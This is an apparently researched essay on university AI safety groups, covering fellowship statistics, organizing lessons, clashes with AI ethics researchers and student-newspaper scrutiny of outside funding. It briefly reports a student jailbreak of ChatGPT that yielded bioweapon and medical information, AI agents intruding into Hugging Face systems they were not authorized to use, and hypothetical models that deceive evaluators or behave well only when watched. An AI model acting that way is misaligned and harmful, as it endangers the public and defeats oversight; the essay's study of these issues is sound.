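Georgia Tech's group publishes separate figures for its technical and policy fellowships in 2025–26.

| Fellowship | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, fall | 150 | about 58 | 39% |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Policy, fall | 94 | about 22 | 23% |
| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 | 78% |

The technical acceptance rate doubled mainly because fewer people applied, and the organizers don't claim that the spring applicants were better. The drop also doesn't mean that the group's reputation suffered. British Columbia's applications fell from 58 to 26 between terms, and its founders had heard from other groups that such a drop is normal.

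The technical cohorts shrank by half, while the policy cohorts kept 85% of their fellows. Online meetings can't explain the difference, because the organizers find it easier to keep people engaged in person, and about 62% of the technical fellows met in person, compared with 37% of the policy fellows. The technical material may have been harder or less interesting, or the technical fellows may have had heavier workloads.

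These figures are good evidence of interest. In one semester, 150 people wanted to spend several weeks on a technical course about AI safety, although 29 of them weren't students. The figures can't show whether the course changed anyone's beliefs. Someone may quit because of exams but still worry about AI, or finish because they like the other fellows but think the argument is wrong. To measure credibility, the organizers would have to ask fellows what they believed before and after the course, including those who quit. It would also help to ask which argument each fellow found least convincing.

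Counts for a single event have the same problem, and they vary a lot. The event page for Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's *Safe AI through Consensus Sampling*, a talk by an OpenAI researcher, lists 115 attendees. At British Columbia, the page for the first meeting of a technical reading group, UBC AI Safety's *F2025* (2025), lists 15, and the pages for the third and fifth meetings list 5 and 7. The speaker's well-known employer probably accounts for some of the difference, and attending a talk takes less effort than reading a paper.

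### Running the group well

Georgia Tech's organizers think professional conduct is underrated. They argue that people won't take a group's claims seriously if its organizers don't seem serious. They advise other groups to start events on time, test their QR codes, send fellowship decisions promptly, and have a second person check emails to important people. They also suggest dressing well for club fairs and telling people what to do next after every event.

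This is good advice, although a punctual meeting is evidence that the organizers are reliable, not that AI is dangerous. Newcomers have little else to go on at first, and may reasonably doubt that people who forget to order dinner for a meeting have checked a long argument about the future.

A group can seem competent without much polish. The founders of the British Columbia group served homemade sandwiches at their launch event and were uncertain about funding. More than 50 people came. Three offered to volunteer, and two of them were core team members by the end of the year. The founders think competent people joined because the event went well.

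Finding people to do this work is hard. An Oxford organizer writes in *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* that students did excellent work on projects they loved, but nobody was enthusiastic about putting up posters or keeping attendance lists. Georgia Tech's group gives would-be organizers a two-week trial of such tasks before selecting organizers. The trial shows who is reliable, but it favors students with time to spare.

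### Exercises and research results

Many introductory courses involve no programming. Richard Ngo's widely used alignment curriculum, for example, is designed for people from a wide range of backgrounds and doesn't aim to teach practical machine learning skills. This suits a general audience but may bore students who came to build things. In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the Harvard and MIT organizers concluded that in 2022 they had focused too much on introductory programs and too little on machine learning engineering and advanced reading groups.

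Georgia Tech's AI safety group ran study groups on the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a demanding set of programming exercises. Participants kept one another accountable and could ask for mentorship, but only 2 of about 40 stayed involved. Students who got stuck had to ask for help, and it was easier to stop. The organizers concluded that a demanding curriculum doesn't work with so little contact, and they ended the program. The group now runs self-contained workshops of two or three hours, including one on AI security that 22 fellows attended.

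British Columbia's version supports this explanation. The group accepted 15 of 26 applicants for seven weekly four-hour sessions with dinner. Justice, a doctoral student in computer science, attended to answer questions. Few participants dropped out, although the sessions covered only half of the introductory chapter. Justice credited luck and the food for the low dropout rate, and said his background had helped a lot.

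But British Columbia's founders measured attendance during the course, while Georgia Tech's organizers counted people who were still involved afterwards. Some of Georgia Tech's other 38 participants may have learned what they wanted and gone to work on safety elsewhere.

A research result gives machine learning students something they can check. In February 2025, Georgia Tech's group showed congressional staff that it could get around ChatGPT's safeguards and make the chatbot produce information about biological weapons and reveal sensitive medical data. Yixiong and Parv say that publicizing the demonstration greatly improved the group's credibility on campus. The demonstration showed that the organizers could find a real weakness in a widely used system, though it didn't show that AI will cause extinction.

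Getting ordinary members to produce a result is harder. British Columbia's organizers offered an optional project during the February reading break, and nobody did one. Only two people came to a short hackathon the week before finals. The next organizers plan to build a project into every program and narrow down the ideas in advance. This should help, since students won't have to find both a good question and free time in the same week.

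### Beginners or experienced researchers

Organizers disagree about whom to prioritize. In *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025), an organizer named Josh, apparently the British Columbia co-founder, argues for focusing on graduate students and skilled researchers. He cites forecasts that AI may soon be able to do almost all remote work, including safety research. If so, he argues, groups should favor people who could contribute meaningfully within two or three years, and prefer small gatherings to large events.

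A commenter replied that people with little experience in AI safety have often produced some of the best work, and that undergraduates may look more promising than graduate students even over a two-year horizon. The argument from short timelines is also weaker than it looks, because a freshman who joined a group when Josh wrote his advice would now be in her third year and could already be doing research.

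In the comments on Yixiong and Parv's post, an organizer from the University of Chicago made a different case for working with beginners. The Chicago group gives students their first research experience, which the organizer thinks can save them about a year on the way to a job in AI safety. Getting there would still take at least three years, but the organizer argued that groups should plan for AI developing slowly because they have more influence if it does. The organizer admitted to being biased, since they gave short timelines a much lower probability than most other organizers did.

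Georgia Tech's organizers weren't persuaded. One replied that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who want to do research with the group have no previous exposure to it, and that a first published safety paper matters more. This may be truer at Georgia Tech than elsewhere, and the 5% figure may also reflect who feels qualified to apply.

The group's admission rates fit its preference for experience. In the fall, it accepted 27% of undergraduate applicants to the technical fellowship and 50% of graduate applicants. In the spring, when it had more room, it accepted 76% of undergraduates and 80% of graduate students. The organizers admit that selection is noisy and that they missed several great applicants in the fall.

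Nobody seems to have asked the students these groups turned away what they think of them. Selectivity may raise a group's standing, since machine learning students are used to competitive labs and internships. It can also tell people that the subject isn't for them. The Finnish data scientist came away from a career-advice podcast thinking that AI safety required a doctorate from a particular research group at a top university. She was a little sad but also relieved, because she no longer had to decide whether the risk was real. (Another student in her club heard the same episode and concluded that motivation was enough.)

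A group's selection criteria also affect its credibility. A student can accept losing a place to someone with more programming experience. One of the Georgia Tech organizers, however, also wrote about finding roles for "the most value aligned undergrads", which seems to mean those who share the group's priorities. Rejecting a skilled student for not sharing them would confirm the suspicion that the group wants believers, and she would probably tell her lab.

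If a group accepts more beginners, their projects may drag on or fail because there are so few qualified supervisors, and other machine learning students will judge the group partly by its projects. A reasonable compromise is to be selective about research places and much less selective about the introductory course. Georgia Tech's organizers now recommend running more fellowships when there are promising applicants, which might have made room for some of the 49 undergraduates their technical fellowship turned away in the fall.

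## Disputes and cooperation with AI ethics and fairness groups

The founders of British Columbia's safety group were eventually outnumbered in their own club by students who worried more about present-day harms than about extinction. Researchers were having the same disagreement before the club existed, often with less goodwill. In a November 2022 talk at the University of Texas at Austin, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert on leave from the university to work on safety at OpenAI, said that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", according to *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024). Aaronson was half joking, since he compared them to the feuding rebels in a Monty Python film, and he was describing researchers in general, not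 students at Texas.

### The ethics side's complaints

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and many people who work on AI policy criticized it. In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, Thorburn and colleagues (2023) collected each side's criticisms of the other. They present the two camps as stereotypes that many people don't match. Because the subject was sensitive, they withheld some of their references and didn't name the people who helped them, so readers can't check every example.

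Ethics researchers complain most about attention and money. They think regulators, academics and funders have only so much of both, and that talk of extinction uses it up while people are losing loans and jobs because of bad algorithms. Gebru called this attention "hijacked". Part of the complaint is about student groups, because ethics researchers also think the safety side is better at recruiting college students. Thorburn and colleagues cite the same source for that claim as for the word "hijack", so it probably rests on the Washington Post's 2023 story about Stanford and isn't separate evidence about campuses.

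Ethics researchers also say that people in the safety movement dismiss their expertise, for example by calling their concerns dumb or treating them as arguments about status. Gebru's departure from Google explains some of the bitterness. According to Time, she lost her job there in 2020 after she refused to take her name off a paper about biases in large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Some of the companies that pushed out people who raised such problems now invest heavily in alignment, although Google itself is not the safety movement.

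Like the skeptical professors, and for much the same reasons, the ethics side considers the extinction argument weak science. It also thinks the argument helps AI companies. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which helps a company attract investors and recruits, and executives who warn about distant dangers can influence how governments regulate present ones. Lazar and Nelson (2023) point out in *AI safety on whose terms?* that major companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems.

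*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses the claims in this last complaint separately. It offers the release of ChatGPT as a simpler explanation for the hype than talk of extinction, since the release could have increased both investment and fear. It also argues that more hype would not necessarily make companies ignore present harms, because those harms can damage their brands. It concedes that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. That seems the strongest version of the complaint, though it concerns how executives use the extinction argument and doesn't bear on whether the argument is true.

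### Jessica Dai on alignment research

Jessica Dai made a more technical criticism as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, she argues that alignment research at AI companies often amounts to making a better product.

Dai's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to make ChatGPT polite. Developers start with a model that can answer questions but might also produce obscenities. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person chooses the one that seems more helpful, honest and harmless. (For Claude, Anthropic had an AI make the choice.) The developers train a second model to predict these choices, then use its predictions to adjust the first model until it gives answers that people would tend to prefer. Dai compares the process to a focus group.

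She asks whose preferences the second model learns. Averaging many people's choices hides their disagreements, and a company will naturally prefer values that suit a general-purpose product. Alignment in this sense also assumes that the person giving the instructions wants something good.

Dai also thinks the method mostly changes how a chatbot sounds. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One produced "Mei Ling" and the other "Mei Chen", and both students were shy, studious and unhappy about their parents' high expectations. Two answers are only an anecdote, and current models may do better. But a chatbot can give a stereotyped answer without being rude, so training it to be polite wouldn't necessarily help.

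Her criticism applies more to companies than to student groups. It leaves out interpretability, the topic that Harvard and MIT's fellows liked best in 2022, and other branches of safety research. She also acknowledges that many people who fear extinction criticize the companies in similar terms. Mukobi, the founder of Stanford's group, may be one of them, since a "G. Mukobi" co-wrote "Safetywashing", a 2024 paper on whether safety benchmarks measure progress on safety. Still, student groups help their members find jobs in AI, and a member who joins a company to prevent extinction may mostly work on making its chatbot more pleasant.

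Dai is less convincing when she argues that every extinction scenario requires people to have handed important decisions to algorithms. She thinks excited talk about powerful AI encourages this. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got into systems that nobody had decided to let them use. Human decisions still mattered, because people at OpenAI had chosen to run hundreds of capable agents. But refusing to delegate is less reliable protection than it looked when Dai wrote.

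### The safety side's complaints

People who worry that AI could cause human extinction complain that ethics researchers reject the possibility of uncontrollable AI without good arguments. Thorburn and colleagues list terms this group objects to, including "fearmongering", "pseudo-religious" and "spicy autocorrect", a dismissive name for language models. Some also say they have been mocked for raising the subject and have feared for their job prospects. In their view, working only on present harms could be futile if AI goes on to cause a far larger catastrophe.

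*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to this kind of dismissal, cites two examples from 2023. A *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today, and a week later the Post's Stanford story called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk". The complaint about the wording is fair, because every disaster that hasn't happened yet is hypothetical, and readers still need to know how likely it is.

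Engineers have a different complaint, which is that ethics researchers may recommend "justice" or "inclusivity" without explaining what a programmer should change in the model. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this the scoping argument. This is sometimes true, but the right response to a harmful system may be a law or a canceled contract, neither of which requires programming.

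The angriest disputes are about motives. Gebru co-wrote a paper about the "TESCREAL bundle". The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR, the research institute she founded, presents the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. The paper links that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement by way of transhumanism, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and ends with a call for researchers to build well-defined systems with a limited scope.

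Safety researchers object that the acronym lumps together separate ideas, so people are blamed for views they don't hold. They are right that an idea's origins can't show that it is false, and a student who learned about alignment from a machine learning paper has no eugenic views to renounce. The history is more relevant to whose interests the movement's founders had in mind when they wrote about humanity's future. Someone who fears human extinction could also accept the advice to build systems with limited scope, because a narrow system should be easier to control than a general one.

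Some ethics researchers reject the idea of two sides. In a post republished by OODA Loop, Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of language models, calls talk of a "schism" ahistorical. The word implies that the two fields were once united, and Aaronson seems to have been unusual in thinking they were.

Thorburn and colleagues think the main disagreement is about probability, which explains a lot of the hostility. People who think the chance of losing control of AI is negligible question the motives of those who warn about it, while people who put the chance at 10% think it is reckless to laugh at the warning. Blunt questioning makes the hostility worse. Thorburn and colleagues had heard of safety people going to ethics conferences and asking researchers directly why they dismissed rogue AI. Such questions may be normal in a safety reading group, but the ethics researchers felt interrogated.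 A student organizer could easily make the same mistake at a campus seminar.

### Do the two kinds of harm have one cause?

An article reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News carried both Gebru's criticism and a reply to the ethics side from Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy. He said that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, but that both they and the feared future harms stem from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended.

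Levine's account fits one of the article's two examples of harms that ethicists worry about, the racist mortgage algorithm, as long as the lender wanted a fair one. It doesn't fit the other, models that scrape artists' work without paying for it, because the developers collect the pictures on purpose and a model that imitates them well is working properly. Better alignment would only make the model more useful to the developers. Surveillance is another exception, since a camera system that correctly identifies every protester does what its buyer wants.

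Even when two harms share a cause, they may need different remedies. A lender can compare its decisions across racial groups and then change the data or drop the model. A similar check might not catch a system that understood the test and behaved well only while someone was watching. Levine's point about a common cause therefore doesn't settle how a funder should divide its money.

Levine could instead rely on a broader definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss what they call the Safety Conception, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. This definition would cover the artists and the protesters as well as the borrowers, but they argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organizations talk. It would also make it harder for Levine to explain why a safety funder should prioritize preventing harms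 from future systems.

His better argument was that others weren't giving the theoretical risks enough attention, partly because they seemed speculative, and he compared them to pandemics before the coronavirus. A donor can sensibly fund work that others neglect without thinking everything else unimportant. The argument was stronger in 2016, when Open Philanthropy began to prioritize these risks, than in July 2023, when he made it. By then leading AI scientists and chief executives had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and Lazar and Nelson noted that Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. An ethics researcher could reasonably ask whether safety work or ethics work was now more neglected. Many on the safety side dispute that their field has more money, and which field has more probably depends on what counts as ethics work.

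Concern about extinction can also be a reason to care about present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing systems could make other existential risks worse. This gives a safety group a reason to study misinformation, for example, without changing its mission. Ethics students might not like this argument, because it treats harm to living people as important partly for what it might lead to.

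### Do extinction warnings make people care less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the distraction complaint. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, some people saw five headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

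The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the complaint that such warnings distract from immediate risks were right, they should also have lowered the ratings of those risks.

| Study (all 2024) | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate risks after extinction headlines |
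|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 (five-point scale) |
| May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42, likelihood up 0.36 (ten-point scale) |
| June | 4,800 in the US | Capability up 0.12 (five-point scale), no clear change in impact or likelihood |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the complaint. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few results would look significant by chance, and after they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It didn't recur in the larger June study, but that study had no British participants, so an effect in Britain remains possible. Across the June groups, people considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones.

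The result is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. It is much weaker evidence about funding, because participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas a funder can't give the same dollar to two projects. The first two studies also asked people to rank the risks, which would capture that choice better, but the article concentrates on the separate ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

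Warning about extinction may be a poor way to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A student group that wants a large membership could emphasize jobs and children instead, although the machine learning students it most wants may not react like the general public.

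Neither study measured how students and departments choose between campus groups. A student may worry about both extinction and biased lending but have only one free evening a week, and a department may have money for only one speaker. A safety club with better food and a paid organizer could draw students away from an ethics club without changing anyone's opinion about which harms matter.

### How separate the research fields are

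Roytburg and Miller measured the division by studying who co-writes papers. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 machine learning, language and AI ethics or safety conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. Papers with keywords from only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed, with keywords from both lists.

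Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field, compared with about 50% if two groups of equal size paired off at random. The figure is less alarming than it sounds because it seems to leave out people who have published in both fields. Among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had published in both, 27% only in safety, and 22% only in ethics.

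The study's percentages indicate that it does not count these mixed authors as a separate group. It reports that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations are within their own field. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, that implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Collaborations within a field are therefore 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the reported total. The study either omits the mixed authors, so its calculation describes only people selected for staying in one field, or assigns each of them to one side, so some of the "internal" collaborations involve people who work on both.

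Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of the concentration arises because a few researchers in any field have huge numbers of co-authors. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are linked within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The fields do look separate, but less so than the headline suggests, and many researchers fall between them.

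In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examine what AI safety research is about. They worry that if people equate safety with preventing extinction, researchers with other motives will feel excluded, and those who doubt the extinction argument will resist safety measures in general. They searched two academic databases for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found through the references of 11 influential works, then screened the full set, which left 383.

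"AI Safety for Everyone", a review of AI safety research, sorts papers into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, data that is wrong or unusual enough to make a model fail. The smallest deals with undesirable behavior and includes the few papers directly about existential risk. The review concludes that AI safety is a wide field that continues older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and other technology.

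This result is partly due to the search terms, since "robust" is a standard word in papers about noisy data and was bound to bring in many of them. The review also left out forums and most preprints, where people worried about extinction do much of their writing, and it ended on November 1, 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these limits. Their review still shows that a professor can spend a career on AI safety without mentioning extinction, which is useful for student groups looking for supervisors to know.

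The review offers less to an ethics student. Discrimination is not among its eight risk types, and privacy and ethical violations appear as parts of other categories. The broad field it describes is mostly reliability engineering, so a club could adopt the review's definition of safety and still have little to discuss with people who study labor or policing.

These studies can't measure how student groups treat one another. Few undergraduates have two conference papers. Professors may never write together because they work in different departments, and publication databases don't record joint panels or shared dinners.

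### Stanford and other campuses

Stanford has student groups for both AI safety and AI ethics. By mid-2023, 100 students had completed the introductory and intermediate discussions at Stanford AI Alignment, according to the Anchorage Daily News. That group mainly asks how developers can control an AI system. Stanford Critical AI is interested in bias and surveillance, and studies people whom a system may harm even if its developers control it perfectly.

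The pause letter that set off the national argument also reached inboxes at Stanford. After Yoshua Bengio signed it, Mukobi emailed the student lists to warn that AI was advancing faster than safety work. He said that "everyone" was starting to notice, and linked each word to a different warning about AI. Students who agreed with the ethics researchers' criticism of the letter presumably did not see themselves as part of that "everyone".

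Stanford AI Alignment did act on one issue that ethics researchers care about. It stopped giving away copies of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after a decades-old message surfaced in January 2023 in which he had made racist claims about intelligence and used a slur. Bostrom apologized for the slur but for little else. Mukobi, who identifies as biracial, called the message "sus" but considered it Bostrom's failure and not the movement's. Gebru would probably disagree, because she argues in her TESCREAL critique that such views are part of the movement's history. It is unclear from the article whether any ethics group had asked Stanford AI Alignment to stop giving away the book.

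Researchers and teachers at Stanford have brought AI safety and AI ethics together in several ways. Thorburn and colleagues cite a workshop on sociotechnical AI safety there as an attempt to bridge the divide, along with informal sessions held alongside an ethics conference and a safety workshop in 2023. Moore and Gottlieb's slides for a Stanford lecture, *Alignment*, quote both the pause letter and a June 2024 statement whose list of risks runs from entrenched inequality to human extinction. Stanford's regular safety course, CS120, covers fairness. Students from either club could attend these without joining the other, so they are evidence of shared subjects more than of contact between the clubs.

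The Post's story is not an account of a fight among Stanford students. It quotes nobody from a student ethics group, and Gebru, the main critic from AI ethics in the article, didn't work at Stanford. Paul Edwards, the skeptic it quotes from the university, helped to run the initiative that sponsored the safety group.

Elsewhere, most documented contacts are between safety clubs and university staff. Harvard's AISST organized events with the Berkman Klein Center, whose researchers study many of the subjects that ethics groups care about. Georgia Tech's organizers spoke on an ethical AI panel. These are good signs, since someone on the ethics side had to agree to take part. But a research center with its own budget and reputation has less to fear from a well-funded club than a student ethics group does.

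The best-documented disagreement took place inside one club in British Columbia. The founders narrowed its programs to extreme risks, and theirs is the only account of how they did it. Someone who had joined to discuss discrimination might reasonably say that the club used that topic to attract people and then changed the subject. The founders could answer that they had always meant the club to be about extreme risks, although its advertising had suggested otherwise.

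None of these accounts describes one student group refusing another's invitation, attacking it in public or sharing a reading list with it. The accounts are mostly about other things, so relations between the clubs on these campuses could be friendly, hostile or nonexistent. The national dispute isn't a good guide, because its leading figures have lost jobs and funding and have been criticizing one another for years, while students in rival clubs may be classmates who work together.

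An organizer who wants to work with the other side could start with terminology. Thorburn and colleagues point out that calling present harms "near-term" makes the people who study them sound shortsighted, and that using "safety" only for extinction implies that discrimination doesn't make anyone unsafe. "Ethics" also misleads, because some of the most prominent moral philosophers who work on AI are longtermists. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, a later version of the essay, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe the two communities as overlapping. A joint event called "What could go wrong with AI agents?" would avoid most of these problems.

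### A shared project on a chatbot

Suppose a university licenses a chatbot to advise students on their courses, and some students suspect that it treats them differently based on their names. Members of a safety club and an ethics club could write 300 questions and submit each one twice, changing only the name. If the chatbot recommends the harder math course in 60% of its answers to one set of names and 45% to the other, both clubs would want the university to fix the problem.

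The clubs would be useful to each other at this stage. The ethics students are more likely to know which groups past systems have treated badly, and to think of interviewing the students who rely on the chatbot. The safety students may know how to look inside a similar open model and check whether it guesses someone's race from their name. Roytburg and Miller recommend a similar combination of interpretability tools for audits and participatory methods for deciding which values a system should follow. They also propose tests that require a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat groups fairly.

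Suppose the students discover that the chatbot also discourages people from seeing a human adviser. Perhaps nobody wanted this, and the company's training rewarded answers that kept students chatting. The safety club would be interested in this as a small case of a system pursuing the wrong goal, and its members would want to know whether a more capable model could do the same without testers noticing. Levine's account would fit this case.

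But perhaps the company did want it, because a university that needs fewer advisers has a reason to renew the contract. Then the chatbot is doing what its developer intended, and aligning it more closely with the developer's wishes would not help. The safety students may still object, but the ethics students would ask more of the relevant questions, such as who approved the contract, whether any advisers lost their jobs, and how a student can challenge bad advice.

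The clubs might also disagree once the company fixes the gap between names. The safety club could be satisfied and move on to testing the next model, while the ethics club might still want the university to hire people instead. They would probably argue about the report, because some of the safety students would think it needed a paragraph on what future systems might do, and some of the ethics students would think that paragraph sounded like free advertising for the company. They could publish the test results together and write that paragraph separately.

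## Outside funding and scrutiny by student newspapers

A safety club and an ethics club on the same campus can have very different budgets, and a student reporter might reasonably ask why. Critics of the outside money mainly complain that donors choose the groups' conclusions, that groups hide who pays them, that the spending is lavish, and that organizers treat members as recruits. Most of the articles behind these complaints are about EA clubs. Those clubs have shared donors, members and a few organizers with the safety groups, but what an EA club spends on a retreat isn't evidence of what a safety group spends.

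### Two Crimson articles in one spring

In March 2023 The Harvard Crimson published a short news report on the Harvard AI Safety Team, the group now called AISST. The reporter described two research projects, one on detecting anomalous behavior by AI systems and one on finding the parts of a system responsible for a particular behavior. The reporter quoted only members of the group and didn't mention money. The group's founder and its deputy director warned that more powerful systems might learn to deceive the people evaluating them.

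Scott and Wall-Feng were far more skeptical in *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, a feature in the Crimson's magazine that spring. Their main subject was Harvard's undergraduate EA club. They sat in on a discussion, interviewed members about careers and charity, and asked the club's president, Nikola Jurkovic, how it used its grants. He said this wasn't his area of expertise, paused for 15 seconds, and added that the club sometimes got funding for activities. The feature gives several funding figures, but only some of that money was for the safety team.

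| What the money was for | Amount | Kind of group |
|---|---|---|
| Renting and refurbishing an office in Harvard Square for one year | $250,000 | Safety team |
| Retreat venue in Essex Woods, 2022 | about $5,000 a night | EA |
| Fellowships for student organizers, fall 2022 | $3.1 million for 116 people | Both, at many universities |
| Grant to Fiona Pollack, February 2022 | $75,000 | EA, with about $14,000 spent on the safety team |
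| Five-year lease on another office in Harvard Square | $8.9 million | EA |

The $250,000 went to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports EA groups. This money seems to be separate from the $151,678 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the safety group's office, since that went through a different organization, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

The fellowships averaged about $27,000 each. Three Harvard students received one, including Alexander Davies, who co-founded the safety team with Pollack. He called his grant "an hourly wage" and said he had quit other jobs to build up the team, but he didn't know whether he was allowed to disclose the amount. Pollack said Open Philanthropy had given her the $75,000 to organize Harvard's EA community. With its approval, she had spent $7,200 on software for the safety team and most of the remaining $6,800 or so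 on lodging for a workshop with MIT's group.

The two articles differ in tone partly because one is a short report on a club's activities and the other is a magazine feature on a movement. Only the feature mentioned that an outside donor was paying for the group's office, but it included little about the group's research.

### The Washington Post and the funder's reply

A July 2023 Washington Post article, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, focused on safety groups. The Post reported that Open Philanthropy alone had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing a "pipeline of talent" to fight rogue AI. A new fellowship could pay student leaders as much as $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance. A group could also receive up to $100,000 a year for expenses.

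Open Philanthropy replied through an employee's comment on an EA forum. The half billion was roughly its total spending on AI over eight years, including EA and existential risk work that was only partly about AI. Less than 5% of that, under $25 million, had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. The $80,000 was for a student who took a gap year to organize full time in an expensive city, and most organizers received much less because the stipend was prorated. For example, if the full amount covered 2,000 hours, a student who worked ten hours a week for 30 weeks would receive $12,000.

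The reply is convincing about the stipend. The Post's "as much as" was accurate, but readers could easily have pictured a sophomore earning a full-time salary for little work. The 5% figure is less useful because it compares the money for students with the funder's other spending, while a student who thinks the safety club has too much money is comparing it with other clubs, such as the chess club. Even $10 million would be a lot of money for student groups, and most of the spending on safety groups was presumably recent, since they began to spread only in 2022.

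The employee also gave one American organizer's $7,500 budget as a typical example: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat. The funder chose the example, but the total is within the range of $2,000 to $10,000 a year that groups commonly requested, according to the program page Open Philanthropy published in 2025. The Harvard office grant would have covered 33 such budgets.

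### Why undergraduate stipends ended

In December 2024, *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) announced that undergraduates could no longer apply for stipends after the end of the year. Effective altruism clubs would have to apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism for all their funding. Open Philanthropy would still pay for safety groups' food, posters and retreats, and would still fund graduate students and full-time organizers who weren't students.

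Rose said the decision was close. In surveys by Open Philanthropy, organizers said stipends made them more motivated and effective and increased their hours, and a few said they couldn't have organized without one. They also said other students often viewed the stipends mildly to moderately negatively, and some were reluctant to discuss them. Paying undergraduates to run a club part time was unusual in other fields. Rose thought students who already had to explain unconventional ideas shouldn't also have to defend their pay.

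Some readers of the announcement disagreed. One argued that if stipends were a good use of money, dropping them to look frugal would waste money and make the groups seem less principled. Another replied that nearly every other student society relied on volunteers for this kind of work, and that paying organizers undercut a group's appeal to altruism. A third wanted an exception for students with financial need, at the wages the university normally paid students. This last objection seems the strongest, because a student who has to work 15 hours a week in the library can't easily run a club for free, and so may miss out on experience that helps people get jobs in the field.

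By then the stipends were fairly modest. One commenter quoted the program's US rate for undergraduates as $21 to $27 an hour. At $24 an hour, the 2022 average of $27,000 would pay for about 1,100 hours, more than a full-time student can easily spare. Probably some 2022 recipients worked close to full time, the rates were higher then, or the total covered some group expenses. We therefore can't infer from the average what an ordinary undergraduate organizer earned.

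In mid-2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university program and handed most of its safety groups to Kairos. It wanted to move its small grants elsewhere and thought Kairos could give the organizers more active support.

Topaz explained how Kairos's replacement program, the Pathfinder Fellowship, would work. A group gets $500 to start, then longer-term funding based on a budget that its organizers draft with an experienced mentor. Groups without a legal entity receive the money through BERI, another nonprofit, on a card with a spending cap, whereas it previously went into an organizer's bank account. Only selected graduate students can receive stipends, so undergraduate organizers no longer earn anything from the program. Kairos didn't plan to change the overall level of funding, so a typical safety group probably still has several thousand dollars a year to spend, but its purchases are easier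 to check.

### Offices and retreats

The best-known example of extravagance concerns EA. Two nights at the venue for the Essex Woods retreat would have cost about $10,000. Scott and Wall-Feng compared this with an estimate from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that donating $10,000 to a malaria charity could save five lives. The retreat's organizers seem to have expected the objection, since their feedback form asked how uncomfortable the spending had made people. The feature doesn't give the number of guests. With 50 guests, the venue would have cost about $100 each per night, which is not extravagant for a weekend away but is more than most clubs can afford.

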